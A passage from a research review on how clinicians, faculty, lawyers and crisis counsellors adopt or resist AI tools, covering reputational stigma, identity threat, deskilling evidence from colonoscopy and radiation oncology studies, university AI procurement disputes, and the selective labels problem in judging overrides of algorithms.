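Describing the AI as a check reversed just over half of the drop in the doctor's skill rating. The clinicians rated the doctor lower for using AI even though they considered it moderately helpful. They gave it 4.30 out of 7 for helping to make the assessment accurate, and 4.96 for a version customised for Johns Hopkins.

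The lower skill ratings could be partly a sensible inference. Choosing a diabetes drug is routine work, so a doctor who relies on AI for it may well know less than one who doesn't need to. But half of the skill score came from clinicians' ratings of the recommendation itself, which was the same in every version. The two halves were almost perfectly correlated, so the clinicians probably thought less of the same recommendation when AI had contributed to it.

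The clinicians volunteered through a mailing list of about 4,000 people at a single health system, so other clinicians may be more or less forgiving. American doctors have also taken up AI quickly since 2024. If nearly everyone uses it, colleagues can infer less about a doctor from her use of it.

Patients may also rate doctors lower for using AI. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025), in *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, showed 1,276 American adults an advertisement for an invented family doctor. Some versions mentioned that the doctor used AI for administration, diagnosis or treatment. Any mention of AI lowered ratings of the doctor's competence, trustworthiness and empathy, and made people less willing to make an appointment. Willingness averaged 3.61 out of 5 with no mention of AI, 3.32 with AI for administration and 3.15 with AI for treatment.

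The effects were small, between 0.16 and 0.41 standard deviations. An advertisement is also an odd way to learn that a doctor uses AI, because it gives people almost nothing else to judge the doctor by. Someone who has seen the same doctor for ten years would probably care less.

Neither experiment shows whether doctors avoid AI to protect their reputation. The best evidence that people do so comes from outside medicine. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 US online workers to sort images with AI recommendations. All of them knew that an evaluator would help decide who was invited back at double the pay. The evaluator saw only the accuracy of some workers, chosen at random, but for the rest also saw how often they changed an answer to match the AI's.

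Workers whose use of AI was visible switched to the AI's answer in 26.2% of cases, compared with 30.5% for the rest. Their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. They did not become better at choosing which recommendations to accept, so they lost some of the AI's benefit. This happened even though everyone knew the evaluator had instructions to judge them on expected accuracy. Telling workers that the evaluator knew their strong track record did not help.

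Almog also let workers choose which trait their public feedback would highlight. More than twice as many chose confidence in their own judgment when the feedback would reveal how much they had used AI as when it would not. They had some reason to worry, because when returning workers rated one another, accepting three more AI recommendations lowered a worker's rating slightly more than one wrong answer did.

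Many hospitals could make a doctor's use of AI just as visible, because their software can record whether she followed a recommendation. But being watched could also make clinicians follow AI more often, since how people act in front of others depends on what they think those others want. The charge nurse in Nevada wanted Adam Hart to follow the protocol, and a nurse under such a manager might follow too many alerts to avoid looking difficult.

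Only four of the 146 NHS psychologists who explained why they did not use AI mentioned fear of being judged. This gives little support to the idea that reputation was a major obstacle for them, though some may have been reluctant to admit the fear or unaware of it.

### Does the threat itself reduce use?

Jussupow and Pye both asked people about threat and willingness to use AI at the same time, so, as in the Stanford survey, either could affect the other. Threat may make people less willing to use AI, or using AI may make it seem less threatening. *Physicians’ Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* reports that physicians who engaged more with AI were more enthusiastic and less apprehensive about it.

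Alternatively, some people may just have a low opinion of AI and rate it as both useless and threatening, in which case the threat itself would not affect use. Pye's results count against this to some extent, because threat still predicted intention to use AI among people who rated its usefulness equally. Moldt and colleagues also found only a weak association between expecting practical benefits from AI and feeling less threatened (a coefficient of −0.14, which could be due to chance). If feeling threatened only reflected a low opinion of AI, that association should have been much stronger.

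However, Moldt and colleagues warn that their result does not prove there is no association. Their sample was small, and plausible values for the coefficient run from roughly −0.3 to just above zero. A few questions about usefulness also cannot capture everything a psychologist thinks about AI, so some of Pye's −0.20 could still come from a general dislike that those questions missed.

Pye's figure could also be too small. Feeling threatened may make people rate AI as less useful, and if so, comparing people who gave equal ratings leaves out part of the threat's effect. Harari and Amir's experiments provide a hint of this, since workers expected slightly less benefit from an AI assistant when they had not asked for its help. The two errors push in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger.

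Harari and Amir's experiments show that unrequested help increases self-threat and makes people less willing to accept the help. They don't establish that the threat causes the unwillingness, because the researchers randomised the kind of help, not how threatened people felt. Unrequested help might annoy people, and the annoyance could make them both report more threat and refuse the help.

Most of this research also measures what people say they would do. Jussupow measured resistance to a system that did not exist, and Harari and Amir reactions to an imagined assistant. Pye asked how often people used AI in clinical work, and 41% said never. But the analysis linked threat to use only through intention, and people reported their own use from memory.

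The participants are also unusual, since about three quarters of the 857 people in the identity threat surveys by Jussupow, Pye, Moldt and Ackerhans were students or trainees. Students seem to feel more threatened than practising clinicians, and they have less say over which tools a hospital buys or how a ward uses them.

Almog's experiment avoids most of these problems because it randomised visibility and recorded what people did. However, it concerned reputation among strangers, and the task was sorting images rather than professional work. A hospital could run a similar test by giving all its doctors the same diagnostic tool and letting managers see the individual records of a random half. If the doctors whose records were visible rejected more good advice, worry about reputation would be the likely reason. To test the threat to capabilities, the hospital could instead let only some doctors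 choose when the tool gives its advice.

### When the fear is accurate

Some statements that researchers use to measure identity threat are predictions that may be correct. One statement on Jussupow's scale is that doctors who use AI may lose status among other physicians, and Yang's experiment suggests that this was true at Johns Hopkins in 2024. Another statement is that non-physicians will monitor doctors' decisions more closely, and a system that requires a signature for each AI prediction makes that easier.

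Reassuring doctors does little good when their fears are accurate. If colleagues think less of doctors who use AI, a hospital might do more good by having respected senior doctors use it openly. If doctors fear losing control over decisions, the hospital could let them decide how the tool fits into their work. Physicians in the German focus groups by Negash and colleagues recommended presenting AI as support rather than a replacement. That may help, but only if the hospital then uses AI as support.

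The NHS psychologists' reasons were often predictions as well. Of the 36 who gave reasons that Pye and colleagues classed as identity threats, 21 mentioned threats to their capabilities, and many of them feared that they would get less practice at thinking through cases and writing reflectively. Twelve were concerned about authenticity, including one who said that work done with AI "would not feel like my authentic voice". Another 11 worried about the human side of therapy.

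A psychologist who writes her own notes because she fears losing skill may be protecting her self-image, her clients, or both. Pye and colleagues accept that such concerns could be a plausible judgment about a real trade-off. Her concern is justified only if professionals who work with AI do lose skill.

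## Do professionals lose the skill they need to check AI?

Many clinicians share the NHS psychologists' worry about losing skill. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) cites an American survey in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried that they would lose skills by relying too much on AI. According to eMarketer's *81% of doctors report AI use, but ‘deskilling’ is a top concern*, 70% of doctors were very or somewhat concerned about skill loss among today's medical students and residents. So far there is little evidence that experienced clinicians lose skill permanently, and very little evidence of any kind about people who learn their job with AI from the start.

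Skill is part of professional identity, and *Deskilling dilemma* argues that too little practice at solving problems also keeps clinicians from forming that identity. Skill also lets professionals catch the AI's mistakes. In 10 of the 100 cases in the earlier example, the clinician was right and the AI was wrong, and she kept her answer in 6 of those 10. If she became less skilled and was right in only 5 of them, but nothing else changed, she would correct 3 of the AI's mistakes instead of 6. The pair's score would fall from 76 to 73, and her hospital might never notice.

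Some checks need only part of the skill. Colonoscopy software draws a box on the screen around anything that looks like a polyp, and a doctor can dismiss a false alarm by looking inside the box. To find a polyp that the software missed, she has to search the whole bowel as if she had no software.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

Doctors use colonoscopy to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's *adenoma detection rate* is the share of colonoscopies in which she finds at least one. It is a standard measure of quality, because patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

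*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. As part of a randomised trial, the AI was automatically switched on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared colonoscopies from roughly the three months before the centres introduced AI with those on AI-free days in the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction, to give the doctors time to get used to the AI.

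Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%). After its introduction, they found adenomas in 145 of the 648 colonoscopies they did without it (22.4%). The drop was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and detection fell at all four centres. Adjusting for patients' age and sex hardly changed the result.

The study was observational, so something other than AI could have caused the fall. One possible cause is Poland's decision to suspend its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, argued in comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that this extra work, rather than the AI, could explain the fall.

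Those numbers probably overstate the rise in the doctors' total workload, because the extra patients partly replaced screening patients whom the study did not count. But the extra patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues did not know why more than a third of the patients had been referred. They also had no record of how long the doctors spent inspecting each bowel, which would have shown whether they were rushing.

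On days with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, also below the original 28.4%. Perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas and the AI helped a little, but it is equally possible that the doctors had got worse and the AI made up about half of the loss.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) also objects that other measures did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. I give this objection less weight than the change in patients.

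The average number of adenomas found per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43. This was about the same proportional drop as in the detection rate, but it could be due to chance. The number of advanced adenomas did not change, but they were so rare that the study could easily have missed a 20% drop.

Even if the AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They had nearly 28 years of experience on average and still did almost half of their colonoscopies without AI in the later period, so they are unlikely to have forgotten within three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that relying on AI made the doctors less motivated and less focused when it was off, and they cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopies with AI. A lapse of attention is just as bad for the patient as a loss of skill, but it should be easier to reverse.

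### A contrary result from Norway

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so the Norwegian percentages are not directly comparable with the Polish ones:

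| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced Norwegian endoscopists found polyps about as well after they stopped using AI as before they started. Their odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times what they had been, with a plausible range of 0.76 to 1.12. This range allows for a small loss of skill, but not one as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69.

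Pedersen and colleagues, including Yuichi Mori, who also co-wrote the Polish study, note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. The harm may therefore fade once doctors no longer use AI. Or the experienced Norwegians may never have come to depend on the AI, since it did not measurably help them.

A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, summarised by Pedersen and colleagues, also found no decline in detection when doctors worked without AI. But doctors may have improved for other reasons during that time, which could hide a loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion?* concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI does not establish how large or lasting the harm is. For colonoscopy, a temporary dip in skill seems more likely than a permanent loss.

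### A year in radiation oncology

Colonoscopy studies measure what doctors find, but not how their habits change. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* studied the introduction of an AI planning tool at a five-site North American hospital system. The tool, which the researchers call RadPlan, drafts plans for aiming radiation at a tumour while sparing healthy tissue. Over 12 months, the researchers held 24 interviews and five workshops, and observed 52 sessions in which staff thought aloud as they worked. The 42 participants were radiation oncologists, medical physicists, administrators and dosimetrists, the specialists who draw up the plans.

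With RadPlan, planning was 15% faster and the plans were slightly better, but some staff had begun to check less. One dosimetrist who used to make three or four candidate plans by hand now often stopped at one or two after seeing the AI's plan, because it looked "good enough". A physicist said that every plan the AI proposed had begun to seem right to him, including the flawed ones. Senior staff still ignored the tool in unusual cases, but some less experienced colleagues trusted it even then.

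Making fewer alternative treatment plans may be a sensible use of time if the AI's plan is good, but a dosimetrist with no other plan to compare it with is less likely to notice when it isn't.

By the ninth month, at least three of the seven dosimetrists said they had become slower or less proficient at planning by hand. When the researchers asked a couple of them to make a plan without AI, they managed it but took longer than they used to. This was an informal exercise with very few people, and most of the other evidence is self-reported. Many participants had also expected from the start that AI would sideline them, which may have made them quicker to notice a decline.

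The staff who feared becoming "AI babysitters" or "button-pushers" worried more about keeping jobs that no longer needed their expertise than about losing their jobs. Some thought managers might come to see them as expensive supervisors for the software, although the hospital did not treat them that way during the study.

### Lost, never learned or no longer needed

*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* distinguishes *deskilling*, losing a skill one already has, from *never-skilling*, failing to develop a skill because AI does the work that would have taught it. A profession can also give up a skill it no longer needs.

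The clearest example of deskilling comes from accounting and does not involve AI. Lenharo describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade. When they lost access to it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The dosimetrists' accounts also suggest deskilling, after less than a year, but are much weaker evidence.

Never-skilling could be the more serious problem, because a trainee who never learned to work alone has no old skill to recover. In a trial by the AI company Anthropic, which Lenharo also describes, 52 software engineers did a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, those who had used AI averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI group did particularly badly on questions about finding errors in code, which is the skill they would need to check an AI's work. The trial covered one task and tested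 people straight away, so it did not measure the effects of years of working with AI.

The few medical studies of trainees are more encouraging. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better on measures of colonoscopy quality, but the study included only six doctors. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* describes an experiment in which 12 residents learned to assess breast ultrasound scans. Those who learned with AI went on to score 52 on average, compared with 54 for those taught by an expert and 38 for those who studied alone. AI may therefore be a good way to teach trainees who would otherwise study alone.

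The less experienced Norwegians did not get worse either. But they had all done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial, so they had already learned the basics without AI. About 17 months also passed between the trial's first and last phases, long enough for ordinary learning to hide a loss of skill. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* pooled five randomised trials and found that trainees and less experienced doctors detect more adenomas with AI. It names their later performance without AI as the priority for research.

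Some skills are not worth keeping. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon at the MetroHealth System in Ohio, once worried that young colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. He explains in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) that the newer techniques improved until surgeons could handle many of those complications without doing so.

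The surgeons could give up the old skill because something else now served the same purpose. Staff could likewise give up planning radiation by hand if the software became reliable enough and hospitals had a backup for when it failed. But if a hospital relies on its staff to catch the AI's mistakes, they still need whatever skill that takes. A dosimetrist might stop drafting plans and remain a good judge of them, as an editor can judge novels without writing any, but none of these studies tested that.

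The evidence shows deskilling in accountants after a decade and suggests it in some radiation oncology staff. Whether it occurs in colonoscopy is in doubt. There is some evidence of never-skilling from software engineering, but almost none so far from medicine.

### What hospitals do about it

Hospitals are already adopting safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgment, Diaz (2026) reports in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma*. Banner Health, an American hospital system, scrutinises every AI tool before it reaches trainees, according to Dyrda (2026) in *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine*. DistilINFO reports that Brooklyn Hospital Center requires anyone who uses an AI tool to understand the underlying task independently. This requirement guards against never-skilling, where people never learn the task at all, but it does not keep them in practice once they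 have learned it.

Some radiation oncology staff practised on their own initiative. One made a plan without RadPlan at least once a week. Another physicist's team tried to predict the software's output before running it, and the closest guess won a free coffee. Players of this game commit to a judgment before seeing how it differs from the AI's, but they are rewarded for agreeing with the AI even if it is wrong.

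There is no good evidence that any of these measures preserves skill. In Everett's trial, some doctors answered before seeing the AI's analysis, but the trial did not measure how well they could later perform without AI. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* proposes monthly drills without AI and a warning when someone approves a plan instantly. The researchers assessed these ideas in two workshops, where 17 people talked through invented scenarios. Mori told Lenharo that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now".

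The Polish study also gives reason to doubt that regular practice without AI preserves skill. Its doctors worked without AI almost half of the time, far more than a monthly drill would provide, and their detection fell even so, though AI may not have been the cause. Drills might still help if doctors were told afterwards what they had missed, which doesn't happen on an ordinary day without AI.

Practice also takes time that managers may want for other things. When a physicist in the radiation oncology study argued for regular manual planning, an administrator replied, "Good luck selling that when we're 15% faster." But a team that made one plan in ten by hand would lose only about a tenth of the time RadPlan saved, a modest loss if the practice turned out to work.

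## How do faculty, lawyers and counsellors respond?

University faculty worry about lost skills too, but mainly their students'. In the Digital Education Council's *AI in Higher Education Global Survey 2026* (2026), 73% of faculty said students use AI at the expense of developing their skills. Faculty also expect a say in how their institution teaches, so some of their sharpest disputes are about who chose the AI. There is much less research on lawyers and counsellors.

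### How many faculty use AI?

The Council, a membership organisation for higher education, surveyed 18,114 faculty in 35 countries and found that 77% had used AI in their teaching, up from 61% in 2025. In the United States and Canada, 54% had done so, up from 51%, but the share who expected to use AI in future teaching fell from 76% to 67%.

Experience made little difference. Use ranged from 69% among faculty with more than 25 years of teaching to 77% among those with 20 to 25 years. (Every other group was below 77%, so the breakdown and the headline figure can't come from the same set of answers. "About three quarters" is probably as precise as the data allow.)

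Fear for their jobs does not seem to stop faculty from using AI. Faculty in the Asia-Pacific region used it most (82%) and were the most likely to see it as a threat to their jobs (20%), while those in the United States and Canada used it least and worried least about their jobs. This is weak evidence because the regions differ in many other ways, but it is consistent with the Nigerian survey in which health workers' fear of replacement had almost no relation to their adoption scores.

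Faculty in North America worry more than those in the Asia-Pacific region about how AI affects people's intellectual development. When asked which of four statements best described their feelings, 55% of North American faculty chose the one saying that AI poses a serious risk to that development, compared with 29% in the Asia-Pacific region.

### Do views about thinking predict use?

*Faculty Orientations Shape Adoption of AI in Research and Teaching* (Atherton, Descamps and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this kind of worry matters more than a professor's age or her university's AI strategy. The study surveyed American winners of the Cottrell award, which goes to early-career scientists for both their research and their teaching plans. It analysed 90 responses, mostly from chemists, physicists and astronomers, out of a community of 572. Seventy of these respondents used AI somewhere in their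 work.

The researchers combined nine survey questions into a score they call *AI pedagogical orientation*. Professors score high if they want to use AI in teaching, feel excited about it and think their students need to learn it. Concern about AI in education lowers the score. People with higher scores were much more likely to use AI:

| Part of the job | Odds ratio | Correlation between score and use |
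|---|---|---|
| Research | 5.00 | 0.59 |
| Teaching | 4.26 | 0.56 |
| Other work | 2.80 | 0.44 |

An odds ratio of 5.00 means that each extra point on the score multiplies the odds of using AI by five. If a professor had an even chance of using AI in her research, a colleague who scored one point higher would have an 83% chance. Career stage (a correlation of 0.09) and university-wide AI initiatives had almost no relation to the score.

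Atherton and colleagues conclude that professors' use of AI depends on how they see its role in the thinking their discipline requires. Their evidence for this is weaker than it seems. One of the most heavily weighted questions in the score is whether the person would like to use AI in teaching, so the score partly predicts use from the wish to use it. The weak correlations for career stage and initiatives are also with the score rather than with use, so the study doesn't directly compare the predictors of use. Encouragement from a professor's own department had a correlation of 0.47 with the score, which suggests that immediate colleagues may matter even if a campus strategy does not.

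The professors' written answers are better evidence for the conclusion. The researchers compared the ten lowest scorers with the ten highest and found that both groups saw benefits and risks. The groups differed on whether the risks were a reason to avoid AI. One low scorer wrote that "deep learning is inherently a slow process that cannot be done quickly". Some low scorers accepted machine learning for analysing data but rejected chatbots. One high scorer admitted that AI had made them more productive but less able to think alone, and treated this as a problem to manage.

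### What faculty regard as their own judgment

Faculty are more willing to hand AI the preparation of a course than the judgment of a student's work. In late 2025, Watson and Rainie (2026), in *The AI Challenge*, asked 1,057 American faculty whether colleagues who used AI in various ways were cheating:

| What the faculty member uses AI for | Legitimate | Cheating | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft of a syllabus | 50% | 30% | 20% |
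| Slides for class | 46% | 32% | 22% |
| Replies to students' emails | 26% | 52% | 21% |
| Grading essays | 10% | 71% | 19% |
| Writing parts of a journal article | 7% | 82% | 11% |

Consistent with this, 88% never used AI to grade. The sample was not random, and the wording may explain some of the gap. The syllabus question said the professor would edit the draft, whereas the essay question did not mention any checking. A professor who read every essay and used AI for a second opinion might have seemed less dishonest.

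Peer review, in which academics judge one another's work before publication, is less clear-cut. About 80% of Watson and Rainie's respondents did not use AI for tasks such as writing reviews. But in a survey by the American Association of University Professors (AAUP), some members said they used it to review manuscripts and grant applications. AAUP's *Artificial Intelligence and Academic Professions* (2025) attributes this kind of use to heavy workloads and to work that universities undervalue. Reviewing requires expert judgment, but universities rarely reward it, and it can feel like a chore to busy academics.

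Faculty's oldest formal claim to authority is over the curriculum. A 1966 AAUP statement gives them primary responsibility for the curriculum and methods of instruction, and the association argues that this covers AI. Most faculty already use that authority in their own courses. Of Watson and Rainie's respondents, 87% had written AI rules for their students, but only 35% said their department had done so, which means a student may face a different rule in every course.

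### Who decides what a university buys?

Faculty have much less control over which AI tools their university buys. In the AAUP's survey, 71% said administrations overwhelmingly lead decisions about AI. The association invited 5,000 randomly chosen members in December 2024, and about 500 replied. Members who felt ignored may have been more likely to reply, so the true share could be lower.

The AAUP wants each university to have an elected committee of faculty, staff and students that reviews educational technology before the university buys it. The committee would keep evaluating the tools after purchase and could have the university cancel contracts for those it found harmful or unhelpful. Faculty could also opt out of using a tool without penalty, though this would protect only the professor who opted out.

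A dispute at California State University shows how little of that kind of control faculty can have. In early 2025 the university announced a $17 million AI initiative that included ChatGPT Edu, a version of the chatbot for education, for all its students and staff. Patrick Lin, a philosophy professor who directs an ethics group at the Cal Poly campus, told the student newspaper Mustang News that nobody had consulted the faculty, although the university's policies required it. An article by Cal State faculty on the AAUP's site quotes an internal slide deck that called the partnership with OpenAI a "huge branding opp."

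The California Faculty Association, the faculty union, filed an unfair labour practice charge in March 2025. According to its *Our Work Regarding AI*, the union argued that management had failed to negotiate over faculty rights and the effects of the initiative. In contract talks, it proposed protections for faculty who use AI and for those who refuse to. Two professors also wrote a petition urging the chancellor to let the OpenAI contract expire and spend the money on saving jobs.

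In Cal State's own survey, slightly more than half of faculty said that AI was having a negative effect on their teaching. The university still renewed its ChatGPT contract, at $13 million a year for three years, according to HSJ Chronicle's *Cal State Faculty Seek Protections as Campuses Test AI Tools*. The survey suggests that an elected committee might have asked hard questions before the renewal, though it doesn't show that buying ChatGPT caused the harm, since students could use free chatbots anyway.

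Faculty had influence mostly after the purchase, through the labour board, contract talks and the state legislature. CalMatters' *Cal State faculty push to prevent AI tools from replacing them* (2026) reports that the union backed a bill to bar the university from replacing faculty with generative AI, and that the bill was close to reaching the governor in June 2026. CalMatters also found few examples of the university trying to replace faculty this way. *Why some CSU faculty are ready for a strike* (Farzan, 2026) reports that union members were still voting in November on whether to authorise a strike, so the AI protections were probably not yet in force.

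A professor's control over her own course is less useful if she has no say in which AI tools her university buys. She can ban ChatGPT from the essays she assigns, but she still has to teach and grade students who were given it by the university. In *AI, Overwork, and Shared Governance* (2026), the University of California Faculty Association, from a neighbouring university system, therefore asks for both kinds of control. It wants instructors to choose the technology in their own classrooms, and the Academic Senate, through which faculty help govern the university, to have authority over AI.

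Some unions have won job protections. A 2026 agreement at Eastern Illinois University forbids layoffs that result directly from generative AI, according to a toolkit from the American Federation of Teachers (AFT, 2026). However, a university could honour such a clause and still buy a chatbot that most of its faculty opposed.

### Teachers who hide their use

The ten teachers of English whom Barnes and Tour interviewed found generative AI valuable for preparing materials, but sometimes concealed their use because others could take it as a sign that they lacked competence or integrity. *From Prefabricated Content to Situated Generation* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of museum staff, summarises these findings in its review of research on other professions.

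Ten interviews cannot show how common this is, but the fear is reasonable, given that 30% of Watson and Rainie's respondents called even an AI-drafted syllabus cheating. If teachers hide AI use from colleagues, some may also hide it from researchers. Survey figures may therefore be too low, especially for sensitive tasks such as grading.

Secrecy may also keep the stigma alive. If the teachers who use AI well say nothing, their colleagues mostly hear about the careless ones.

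Meng and colleagues also describe a year-long study by Fathi of eight language teachers, whose sense of professional identity changed as they brought AI into their work. Fathi explicitly rejects the idea of a straight path from resistance to acceptance. A single survey could find such a teacher enthusiastic or wary, depending on when it was done.

### Lawyers and their professional duties

Lawyers ask both whether a tool is useful and whether their professional duties allow them to use it. Meng and colleagues summarise interviews with 44 American legal professionals, in which lawyers judged AI by their duties of competence, confidentiality and candour. They also considered how AI might affect legal institutions.

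A lawyer's duty of *competence* requires her to have the knowledge and care that the work demands, so she must be able to tell whether an AI-written argument is sound. Her duty of *confidentiality* requires her to protect what clients tell her, so she must know where a document goes when she uploads it to an AI tool. Her duty of *candour* requires her to be honest with the court, so she must not cite a case that the AI invented.

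Lawyers have duties to be accurate and to keep clients' information confidential, and a chatbot can meet either duty without meeting the other. Even one that never made a legal error would be unacceptable if its supplier could read clients' secrets. Better accuracy would therefore remove only some of a lawyer's reasons for caution. The technology acceptance model leaves out professional duties, as well as professional identity.

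Competence can also be a reason to use AI. If a tool reliably found relevant cases that lawyers missed, a lawyer who refused to use it might serve her clients worse. The interviews show how lawyers reason about such questions, but not how many use AI or how well those who use it fulfil their duties.

### Crisis counsellors and the clients who ask

The best evidence on counsellors comes from a crisis hotline in India that gives free support over WhatsApp. In March 2025 it added an AI "copilot" that drafts a reply when a counsellor asks for one. The counsellor can send, edit or discard the draft. *Benefits and Barriers to Human-AI Teaming for Crisis Counseling* (Pham, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 20 counsellors, a survey of 56 and an analysis of the edits in 27,778 messages.

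In the survey, 98% of respondents found the copilot helpful, 79% said it reduced their stress and 70% said it improved their skills. But in the interviews, 11 of the 20 counsellors (55%) worried about losing skill, and 14 (70%) had cut their use of it after clients questioned whether they were talking to an AI.

The two sets of figures differ partly because of who answered. The survey went only to counsellors who had used the copilot for at least a month, which left out anyone who had quickly given up on it. The researchers made sure to interview some people who used it little or not at all. Interviewers could also ask about worries, whereas survey respondents had to bring them up themselves. The interview figures may also be somewhat high, because a theme counted even if only one of three coders found it in a transcript.

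Seventeen of the 20 interviewees described some improvement in their skills, so at least eight must have described both improvement and a fear of losing skills. One counsellor avoided the copilot to learn the work herself. Another feared that relying on it would leave her unprepared for phone calls, where she would have no draft to read. The study did not test anyone's skill without the copilot, so it cannot show whether their skills improved or declined.

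The counsellors who cut their use were responding to a real suspicion among clients, but using less AI may not remove it. At the same hotline, clients suspected AI in 1.5% of conversations that involved none, and that share rose from 0.8% in June 2024 to 2.6% in March 2025. Some counsellors thought that instant replies, perfect grammar and formal phrasing revealed the copilot's use, but a counsellor who types quickly and carefully without it might arouse the same suspicion.

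It is also unclear whether cutting back on the copilot helps clients. Pham and colleagues did not measure how clients fared, but they cite earlier work at the hotline in which counsellors with the copilot did better on 23 measures of quality. A counsellor who gives it up to seem more human might therefore give worse support. But 21.5% of the clients who suspected AI said outright that they preferred a human, and someone in crisis who feels deceived may stop writing.

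Many counsellors seem to have compromised by rewriting the drafts. When they made substantial edits, they removed a question 55% of the time and an expression of empathy 33% of the time, and added empathy only 7% of the time. This is surprising, because survey respondents volunteered help with empathetic phrasing more often than any other benefit. Perhaps they found the drafts useful as a reminder to be kind, but thought the empathy was overdone. One interviewee said "They're still not my sentences" and remained uneasy about the results.

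### How do these professions compare with medicine?

Nearly every group fears that AI will erode skills. Doctors and counsellors worry about their own, while faculty worry mostly about their students'. Faculty can therefore use AI freely in their research and oppose it in their classrooms without contradicting themselves. For example, a physicist who learned to program before chatbots existed may think she can check AI's code but doubt that her first-year students will ever be able to.

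The fear of looking incompetent also recurs, but it seems to depend on how people come to use the tool. Language teachers hid their use, and clinicians at Johns Hopkins gave lower ratings to a doctor who used AI. Pham and colleagues found no evidence that the copilot affected counsellors' standing among their peers. This may be because the hotline introduced it for everyone and encouraged its use, so colleagues could infer little about a counsellor's ability from a request for a draft. They can infer more when a teacher decides on her own to use ChatGPT.

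Licensing affects how professionals can object. A lawyer or doctor who relies on bad AI output may have to answer to a regulator, which gives them a personal reason for caution and a respectable ground for refusing a tool. University teachers usually don't have a licence at stake, so they rely on faculty senates, unions and contracts, which suit disputes about university-wide decisions. Those routes are slow, and at Cal State they did not prevent the purchase or the renewal.

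Client contact matters most when the service consists of what the professional says or writes. Someone who writes to a crisis hotline wants another person to write the reply. The NHS psychologists who worried about their "authentic voice" had a similar concern. A patient waiting for a scan result may never meet the radiologist and probably cares more about whether the reading is right than about who made it, although people rate doctors somewhat lower for using AI.

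It also matters whether professionals can check AI's work before anyone else sees it. A lawyer can throw away a bad draft, and a teacher can fix a worksheet before class. The museum staff in the study by Meng and colleagues could not always check first, because some exhibits generate text while visitors stand in front of them. The researchers interviewed 23 staff at Chinese science museums in 2023 and most of them again each year until 2026. Early on, many were wary of AI. They then began to use it behind the scenes and in limited trials with visitors, and only later described routine safeguards such as restricting what the AI could draw on. One who had said in 2023 that museums should not adopt AI called its contribution "undeniable" two years later.

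## When professionals overrule AI, are their decisions better?

Studies of real decisions suggest that most bail judges in one American city did worse when they overruled an algorithm, as did hiring managers who often went against a job test. Child-protection workers seem to have used their discretion better. In medicine, there is little good evidence on whether overrides help patients. A teacher can usually see whether she was right to throw away a worksheet that AI wrote, but a judge who overrules a risk score often never finds out whether the decision was right.

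### The outcomes nobody sees

When a judge jails a defendant before trial against an algorithm's advice, nobody can find out whether he would have come to every hearing and committed no crime, so if jailing him was a mistake, it goes undetected. If she releases someone against the algorithm's advice and the police arrest him again, her mistake is plain.

Researchers call this the *selective labels problem* because the decision determines whether anyone observes the outcome (the "label"). It also affects hiring, because a firm never learns how well rejected applicants would have done the job. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) points out that in child protection, some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, are observed only for families that were investigated.

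The same gap affects what an algorithm learns. According to *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), a model trained on such records predicts outcomes only for the kind of people humans had already selected. A model trained on investigated families may learn little about families that workers saw no reason to visit.

Comparing people with the same risk score does not solve the problem if the professional knew something the algorithm did not. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) addresses this difficulty. Two defendants may have the same score, but the judge may jail one because a report says he threatened a witness. The other man's good behaviour after release is weak evidence of what the jailed man would have done.

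### How chance assignment helps

In many courts, the judge a defendant gets depends mostly on who is on shift. Some judges are much more lenient than others and release people whom a stricter colleague would have jailed. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes how earlier bail studies used this variation to compare judges with algorithms.

Imagine two judges who each get 1,000 defendants, more or less at random, so the two groups are alike. Judge A releases everyone, and 150 (15%) miss a court date or get arrested again. Judge B releases 800, and 128 of those (16%) do.

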